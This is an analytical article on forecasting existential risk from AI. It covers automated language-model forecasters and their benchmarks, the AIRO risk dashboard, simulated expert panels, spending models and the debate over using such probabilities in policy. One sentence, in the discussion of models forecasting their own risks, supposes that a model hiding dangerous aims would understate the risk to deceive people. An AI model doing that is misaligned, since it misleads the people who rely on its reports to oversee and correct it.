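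Premise 5 is different because no trial could settle it. Suppose events confirmed the first four premises, which would mean that AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage. If two people both kept Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6, one who gave premise 5 a 10% chance would put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 9.5%, and one who gave it 90% would put the risk at 86%. The way governments responded to the damage would offer some evidence about who was right.

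## Language models as risk forecasters

A detailed risk model may need hundreds of probabilities, which a language model can produce in minutes but human experts are slow to supply. By the second half of 2026, the best automated forecasters were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months. It is much less clear how far that accuracy extends to forecasts of catastrophes.

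### How an automated forecaster works

An automated forecaster is usually a commercial language model inside a program that takes it through a research routine. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried one from the company FutureSearch, asking for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the program had three copies of the model working on separate parts of the problem, and they had read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance, cited 212 sources and charged $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

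Other systems follow much the same steps. The start-up Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then forecast from the remaining articles, and another model compares their reasoning and chooses a final forecast. Breaking up the question seems to help. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that it lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on questions about events in late 2025.

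Developers also run the same question several times, because a model's answer varies between runs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, five times at each setting. With a single run, 46% of the variation in the answers came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting. Averaging five runs cut that share to 15%.

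Many developers then correct the result for past bias. They commonly replace the log-odds of the forecast, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with *a* + *b* times the log-odds, choosing *a* and *b* to fit questions that have already resolved. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Like extremizing, it has a weakness with rare events, because it can change small probabilities by a large factor. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. Some successful bots also cap their forecasts, so that one misread article can't ruin a season's score. A cap at 1% and 99% worsens a tournament score only slightly, but it would make any estimate of extinction risk at least 1%.

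### The evidence for parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuing test of the same name. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak in through training data or search results. Most earlier claims that models had matched superforecasters relied on questions that had already resolved, where such leaks are possible.

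Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Since humans and models answered different questions, the scores have to allow for difficulty. On a market question, a forecaster's adjusted score is

(*p* − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²,

using the price on the day the forecast was due. If the market said 30%, the forecaster said 40% and the event happened, the score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A negative score beats the market.

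Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. A value of 0.41 means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi ranked slightly ahead of superforecasters on market questions.

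ForecastBench also converts a Brier score *B* into an index, (1 − √*B*) × 100, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the institute's published data to work out what the index means for market questions. The table shows the figures as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The institute's simple test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
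| The same models, with the market price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The simple models had almost no skill when they couldn't see a market price, and when they could, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters showed reasonable evidence of beating the market, and both had also seen a price. No market offers a usable price for human extinction, so a forecaster that relies on prices would lose its best source of information when forecasting it.

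Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had complained about the institute's presentation since early 2026. A February summary of a LEAP survey called superforecasters the group most "bullish" about automated forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary had left out the superforecasters' reasons. Many thought an early win would mean little, because the questions favoured machines and the institute kept testing new systems, which made a lucky win more likely.

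Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made a stronger objection to the July announcement. The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and the original tournaments showed that teamwork makes people more accurate. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved. However, the benchmark is the median of all 39 forecasts, which is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster's. The institute accepted that its comparison was becoming less reliable and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

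Metaculus avoids comparing bots with an old human score by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions at the same time. The bots' score is roughly 100 times the average of ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability) for what actually happened. It was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the summer of 2026, a difference of well under 1% that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

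Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, support the same conclusion. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August a bot led the summer contest, with four other bots in the top ten. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares these to exhibition results because the conditions are looser than in a controlled test. The Metaculus comparison with professionals is better evidence. It supports the view that AI systems match professionals on short questions, and it doesn't rely on anything from 2024.

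### AIRO's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO on 11 September 2026, partly because of these results. The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

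A catastrophe is again an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. The first forecasts date from 10 September.

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The figures for AI are well above those of LEAP's experts, who gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, which is the average of the other two estimates, so Opus 5 was the outlier and the mean of all four was 5.25%.

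AIRO also covers the disempowerment of humanity by AI and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. The forecasts of total harm use several severity levels, each of which can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a high probability of reaching it doesn't necessarily mean a high probability of many deaths.

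Finally, the models forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months. Their median forecast for 10 March 2027 was a score of 176 on the Epoch index. The institute then had each model assume a higher score, which that model had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. This raised the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. The forecast is conditional, not causal, so faster progress might not itself cause all of that increase.

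### What skill on short questions is worth

Accuracy on questions about the next few months gives some reason to trust a forecaster on the next few years. It shows that the forecaster can find relevant facts, start from a sensible base rate and avoid overconfidence. But a language model that matches superforecasters shares the limits of their record, which provides almost no evidence on whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

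Superforecasters have also done badly on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Automated forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as Alexander noted, so AIRO's estimates for 2030 and 2050 may be too low.

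The factor of 1.42 needs particular caution. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question means. The researchers he spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually, and were working on a new test.

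#### Four models, or fewer?

Four forecasts contain less information than they appear to if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* models is then about as reliable as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.8, four models are worth 1.2, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.25. Nobody knows the correlation for catastrophic risk, but there are reasons to think it is high. All four models at launch came from two companies, and all had learned from much the same public writing about AI.

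Kauk asked 241 language models the same question that the 2023 survey asked AI researchers, and the models' answers were much closer together. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, with a median of 10%, and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. Answers from models released after early March 2026 varied even less. The models came from 33 developers, so drawing AIRO's panel from more companies might not make it much more independent.

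The most likely explanation is that the models repeat what people have written. 18% of them referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in their explanations. The median researcher in the best-known poll gave 5% on this question, so the models don't simply copy that poll. Kauk suggests that they reflect an average of human writing, shaped by further training. AIRO's models could have this problem more directly. A model that searches the web for evidence about AI risk may find LEAP's estimates, or AIRO's from the week before, and could then repeat a published number and seem to confirm it.

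The models are also forecasting the effects of systems like themselves. A model might have useful information about its own abilities, and experiments have found that models can partly predict their own behaviour. In Kauk's study, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This could reflect self-knowledge, but a more capable model may also have retained more of the literature written by people worried about AI. AI companies decide how their models talk about AI risk, and they have a commercial interest in what the models say. A model that was hiding dangerous aims would have a reason to give a low estimate, and the estimate alone wouldn't reveal the deception.

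#### The case for using them anyway

The Forecasting Research Institute presents automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones. Models can answer hundreds of questions, at many levels of severity and for many dates, and repeat the exercise every week without fatigue. A weekly human panel would be extremely expensive, and many of its members would probably stop trying. The institute also argues that if automated forecasting is now among the most accurate methods, it would be odd to leave it out of the debate.

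This case is stronger for changes in risk than for the level of risk. If all four models put the risk at twice its true value, a sudden doubling of their estimates would still be informative. But the change has to be larger than the variation between runs and come from the same models. AIRO replaces its models as better ones appear. Replacing Opus 5 with a model that gave 7% for 2050 would raise the median from 6% to about 7%, even if nothing else had changed.

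### Tests that don't need an outcome

Some tests of a forecaster work even if the event never happens. The simplest checks whether the forecasts are logically consistent. The risk by 2050 can't be lower than the risk by 2030, an AI catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, and a disaster that kills at least a million people can't be more likely than one that kills at least 100,000. AIRO's headline figures pass the first two checks.

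Subtracting the AI column from the any-cause column gives a rough figure for all other risks, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. This figure is 0.03% for the first 12 months, then averages about 0.18% a year to the end of 2030 and about 0.09% a year from 2031 to 2050. There is no obvious reason for these risks to rise sixfold in September 2027 and then halve after 2030. Part of the pattern may come from rounding or from subtracting one median from another, and some disasters would take more than a year to kill a tenth of humanity. But the models may also give very small numbers whenever a deadline is close. Each model's separate forecasts would help show which explanation is right.

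Consistency is only a minimum requirement. Dividing every figure in AIRO's table by ten would leave it just as consistent.

A good forecaster should also give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt put the question inside a fictional story, even though they had the same news articles. Kauk used only one wording, in English, so his 10% might depend on that wording. Researchers could repeat the institute's experiment with percentages and odds hundreds of times on AIRO's models, varying the format and the examples separately. This would cost far less than a human survey.

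#### Worlds that can be replayed

The institute is also testing models on Freeciv, a free computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, ask a model how likely one side is to win, and play on from the same point many times. If that side wins 300 games out of 1,000, the right answer was about 30%. Researchers can also change one thing in the saved game, such as who controls a city, and measure the effect. This gives them a known answer to a causal question, which is almost never available in the real world.

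Researchers could use replays to test forecasts of very rare events. In 10,000 replays, an event with a 1% probability should happen about 100 times and one with a 0.1% probability about 10 times, so researchers could easily tell which forecast was right. A model that did well would show a skill that no forecasting tournament has been able to measure. But the real world is much harder to forecast than a game with fixed rules, so researchers would learn more from a model's failure than from its success.

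#### Simulated Delphi panels

Language models can also take the place of a panel of experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave copies of a model different expert roles and ran a Delphi study with them, using another copy as the organiser.

They first asked panels of five to estimate how often a particular AI agent succeeds at a set of hacking tasks, given other agents' results. The correct answers were already known. The two leading models they used were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other agents' results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the panels became much less accurate. This is a good sign, because estimates should get worse when evidence is removed. But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the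 test.

Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on AI-assisted cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, had found large differences for ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz also found a persistent gap in a ransomware study, but they traced it to an ambiguity in what the experts were supposed to assume. They clarified the question and ran it again, which would have taken months with people.

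A language model's agreement with human experts is only modest evidence for its forecast, because the model learned partly from what experts have written. Assigning a model different roles may not make its forecasts much more independent. Metaculus found little or no benefit from giving bots several personalities, though its tests were small.

The simulated and human panels differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on numbers with no upper limit. In one of the hacking tests, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the agents they had seen. Forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100 has both difficulties, because it covers many decades and depends on systems more capable than any that exist now.

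## Using the forecasts to plan risk reduction

In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.73%. A government with money to spend on safety this year has to choose a plan before it knows which estimate is closer, and the best plan depends on more than the size of the risk.

### What a planner needs to know

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much a society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula for the best share of national income, *s*:

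*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American regulators value an average life at about $10 million, or 180 years of one person's consumption. Multiplying 180 by cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income. The calculation counts only people who are already alive.

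Jones's fuller model assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove, and gives a much larger optimal spend of 15.8% of national income. Halving the assumed risk lowers the optimal spend to 8.3%. If all his other baseline values stay the same, it falls to zero once the ten-year risk drops below about 0.24%. The XPT superforecasters' 0.03% chance of extinction by 2050 is well below that threshold, while the AI experts' 1.1% is above it even after allowing for the longer period. The model therefore implies spending nothing under the superforecasters' forecast and several per cent of national income under the AI experts'.

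The best amount to spend depends just as much on how much risk the money would remove. Jones assumes that spending one year's income would eliminate half of the removable risk. If it would eliminate less than about 15%, the best amount is again zero, even with a 1% risk. Nobody has measured this share, and it receives far less attention than P(doom).

Planners also need to know when a disaster might happen, since a programme that takes ten years to set up can't prevent one that is three years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, suggests matching each policy to the evidence that should prompt it. Security rules should respond to the capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells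 it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are visible, as long as the government has already set up the schemes to provide it.

Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two risks, where the chances of survival are 4% and 40%. Raising the lower chance to 9% is better than doubling the higher one to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is only 3.2%. In one of the paper's experiments, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

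This matters less at the levels of risk that most forecasters give. If the survival chances are 98% and 99%, adding one percentage point to either has almost the same effect. A planner can then add up the percentage points of risk that each programme removes.

### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The planner can afford only one of two programmes. Programme X would cut the AI risk by a tenth, whatever its size. Programme Y would cut another extinction risk, such as engineered pandemics, by 0.15 percentage points.

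The planner's overall probability of extinction by AI is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%.

X therefore removes 0.208 points on average, which beats Y's 0.15. If the planner could learn the true risk before choosing, X would remove a full point in the dangerous case. In the safe case X would remove only 0.01 points, so the planner would switch to Y. The average would be

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.32 points.

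Knowing the truth is worth 0.112 percentage points, or about nine million lives in expectation at today's population. All of that value comes from the safe case, where the planner would otherwise waste the money on X.

Real research never offers certainty. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, is worth 0.056 points, half as much as certainty. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the planner would choose X whatever it found. Even if it pointed to the lower risk, the chance of the higher one would fall only from 20% to 14%, and X would still remove slightly more than Y (0.151 points). A study of AI risk that is right 80% of the time may be a lot to hope for, since even the best crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration could be expected to narrow the disagreement only a little.

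If the delay reduces what both programmes can achieve by more than 35%, waiting is not worthwhile, even for perfect knowledge. One compromise is to spend half the money on X now and the rest after learning the truth. This removes 0.264 points if the delay does not make either programme less effective.

X is better than Y whenever the AI risk is above 1.5%, so evidence matters to this choice only if it could move the planner's estimate across that threshold. Replacing an estimate of 4% with a much more careful estimate of 9% would not change the choice. It would not change the choice if Y removed 1.2 points either, because Y would then be better at both estimates. The XPT's median forecasts for extinction by AI by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, fall on opposite sides of 1.5%, so their disagreement matters here. If Y removed only 0.02 points, both groups would choose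 X despite their disagreement.

A forecast may also be accurate about the wrong thing. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures may have been right, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether mainframes or smaller machines, such as laptops and games consoles, would meet that demand.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

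The planner in this example started with an 80% chance of one risk and a 20% chance of another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would ask where those numbers came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find such forecasts helpful but argue that governments should not act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI has neither the similar past cases needed for an inductive estimate of risk nor the reliable theory needed for a deductive one. Sherlock Holmes can deduce that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds because he has worked out almost everything about the man's behaviour. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. People have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that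 it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this much shakier than the asteroid models, and even an accurate prediction of AGI's arrival would provide no information about the risk of losing control of it.

That leaves subjective judgement, which varies widely. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI would cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

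They argue that a good track record wouldn't help much, because it can't reveal whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with the log score that the first is better, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

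These figures exaggerate the problem. Only one question in a hundred in their test concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities between 0 and 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough with the log score. That is still three times the total number of questions Moore and colleagues had from three years of the government tournament, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point holds.

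They also expect most of the errors to be overestimates, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and concern about existential risk is common among forecasters. They add that proper scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range, because these rules reward reporting the mean of one's beliefs, which may be well above the median.

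The rest of the argument is about legitimacy. Governments have to justify their use of power, and a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, for example, would definitely disadvantage the people and companies who use them, in return for protection against a danger that many of them don't believe in. Unlike someone who picks the winner of a horse race, a minister who relies on a forecaster's 10% owes people an explanation.

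### Which parts of the argument survive

One reply is that a government acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. A minister who ignores all the forecasts and funds Y has made the choice that would be right if the AI risk were below 1.5%. If that assumption is too low, it is harder to challenge when nobody has stated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it has no better reference class, theory or track record than the forecasts they reject. A reader commenting under their essay makes the same point, arguing that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why governments shouldn't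 also insist on policies that help if the risk is high.

For planning, it is wrong to say that scoring rules inflate the estimates. In the example, the planner's mean is 2.08% and the median is 0.1%. Relying on the median would lead the planner to choose Y and remove 0.15 points of risk instead of 0.208. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if anyone's estimates deserve some trust, it is the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. Results on the XPT questions about AI that have since resolved favor the AI experts, though there are few such questions.

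Narayanan and Kapoor compare some of the reasoning about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt that God exists. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats extinction as almost infinitely bad because of all the people who might live in the future. But the case for spending money doesn't depend on counting those people. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and Jones's model supports that conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures, which is why they want a very solid basis for the 1%.

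The concern about legitimacy is more persuasive, though it too applies both to restricting AI and to building it. Restrictions burden people who reject the forecasts, and building AI exposes everyone to a risk that many haven't accepted. Both policies rest on beliefs that reasonable people dispute. Still, the usual presumption in favour of liberty gives some reason to demand more justification for a ban than for a research grant.

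Planners need to know how much difference one further policy would make to the risk from AI, and they can ask forecasters for this directly with a carefully worded causal question. Another reader therefore goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI because it has no baseline that excludes efforts to reduce the risk. Estimates of the risk from asteroids do have such a baseline, since they leave out human efforts to deflect them, so a planner can see what those efforts would add. AI lacks one because companies make their systems more controllable in the normal course of building products.

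Even so, no past cases, accepted theory or forecasting record can establish whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. A survey average therefore can't by itself justify a costly restriction, and anyone who offers a number should explain how they reached it. But this uncertainty isn't a reason for planners to assume the risk is low. If plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1.5%, planners need a way to decide without knowing which estimate is right.

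### Planning without a single probability

#### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes separating randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 17%. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 67%. The gap between the two is ignorance, and it would disappear if you saw the other three sides.

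An expert on AI can similarly divide 100% among certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. This can clarify what people disagree about. Lohn points out that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, who gave 0.1% and 25%, might both have had a Belief of 0.05%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, so this is only a possibility.

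Combining experts' forecasts is harder. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe a 15% probability, another gives it 20%, and both assign the remainder to safety. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight on which they contradict each other. Yager's rule treats this contradiction as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, which gives catastrophe 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. If the remainder instead represents the experts' ignorance, both rules give very different results from these.

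| What the experts meant by the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Ignorant | Either | 32% | 100% |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. The 4.2% also depends on an implicit starting point of even odds of catastrophe, with 15% and 20% treated as two independent pieces of evidence for safety. A planner who started from 0.1% would treat the same forecasts as evidence of danger and end up at 98%.

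The method doesn't settle the choice between X and Y. A probability of 2.08% might come from an expert with no ignorance, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 2.08% and X is the better choice, as before. It might also come from an expert who is 90% ignorant, with a Belief of 0.2% and a Plausibility of 90%. X would then reduce Belief by 0.02 percentage points and Plausibility by 9. Anyone who gives Plausibility even 2% of the weight will choose X. But Plausibility is high for any danger that people know little about, including an alien invasion, so relying on it would direct money to whichever risk people understand least.

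Lohn's simplest recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the disaster. This is more useful than the arithmetic, because an expert who has to assess the evidence on both sides can't present ignorance as a sign that the risk is low.

#### Ranges and robust plans

A planner could instead accept that the risk lies between 0.1% and 10% without saying how likely each end is. The choice then depends on the planner's attitude to mistakes. Someone who wants the best result in the worst case chooses Y, which always removes 0.15 points, while X might remove only 0.01. Someone who wants to limit regret compares each plan with the best choice in hindsight. This person chooses X, because it removes at most 0.14 points less than the best choice, while Y could remove 0.85 points less.

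If each programme's benefit grows in proportion to its funding, the planner can also divide the money.

| Plan | Points removed if the risk is 0.1% | Points removed if the risk is 10% | Largest regret | Average with the original 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on X | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.208 |
| 86% on X, 14% on Y | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.200 |
| Half on each | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.179 |
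| All on Y | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.150 |

The 86% split has the smallest possible regret and gives up only 0.008 points on average compared with spending everything on X, so a planner who distrusts the probabilities loses very little here by doing without them. The result still depends on the ends of the range. If the upper end were 1% instead of 10%, X could never remove more than 0.1 points and Y would be better across the whole range. Deciding that 10% is a serious possibility and 50% isn't takes the same kind of judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

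Governments can also look for policies that would be worthwhile in almost any future. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures to make society more resilient, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They would judge every AI policy partly by whether it produces better evidence. Sarma and colleagues favour similar measures, and compare this approach to how defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

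Such policies are a sensible place to start, but they cost money, so a government has to compare them with other ways to spend it. The belief that they are worthwhile also hasn't been enough to get them adopted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* blames this on a sluggish federal government and on society-wide changes being harder to justify than rules for AI companies.

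The most disputed policies help in some futures and do harm in others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that releasing powerful models openly would spread power and strengthen society's defences if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously recommend promoting open releases for now, while preparing to change course. That recommendation makes sense only if they think AI is likely enough to develop like earlier technologies for the expected benefits to outweigh the expected harm.

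Planners need to know which developments should make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that those who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research. They warn against treating such events as automatic triggers for action, because AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. But planners who never commit to a response in advance may find a reason to ignore each warning.

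### Have forecasts changed any decisions?

A forecast is useful to a planner only if it can change what the planner does. There is little public evidence that forecasts have this effect. The 2026 forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with few results. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year. He can point to lives that malaria charities have saved, but says he can't find a case in which a forecast made an important decision demonstrably better. He thinks forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

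The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream I've long had for it", and that the institute's typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and advised senior American national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether anyone decided differently as a result.

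His clearest public example concerns Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. XPT participants expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their answers suggested that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. These results helped persuade the grantmaker to ask for proposals for better benchmarks. This was a good use of a tournament, although the forecasts of extinction played little part in the grantmaker's decision.

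Forecasts that influence a decision can also make it worse. A critic in the same discussion argued that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened the companies' safety policies. The chief executive answered that this work mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. Another commenter objected that influencing a decision doesn't prove the decision was improved, and the chief executive agreed.

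A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, partly agreed with the critics in a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated*. He said that most of the money had gone to platforms and research when it should have gone to helping institutions use forecasts. His organisation had advised leading AI companies and was working with a British minister's team on a central policy. The post's author warned people who work in forecasting, including the institute's chief executive, to assume that they overrate its usefulness.

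In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the submitted projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. But Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants through other funds, and its staff often predict how grants will turn out, so the closure is only weak evidence that it has lost confidence in forecasting.

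Sarma and colleagues give one reason why governments make so little use of forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. The institute's chief executive also says that decision-makers find forecasts of a policy's effects the most helpful. The biorisk study, which estimated how much safeguards would lower the danger, is closer to what they need than any P(doom). But politicians may respond more readily to something simpler. A senator's briefing on superintelligence came within a week of Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", which wasn't based on a tournament or model.

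Researchers could directly test whether forecasts change officials' decisions by giving a forecast to a randomly chosen group and comparing their decisions with those of officials who didn't receive it. One commenter, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research, was running such a trial and knew of no others.
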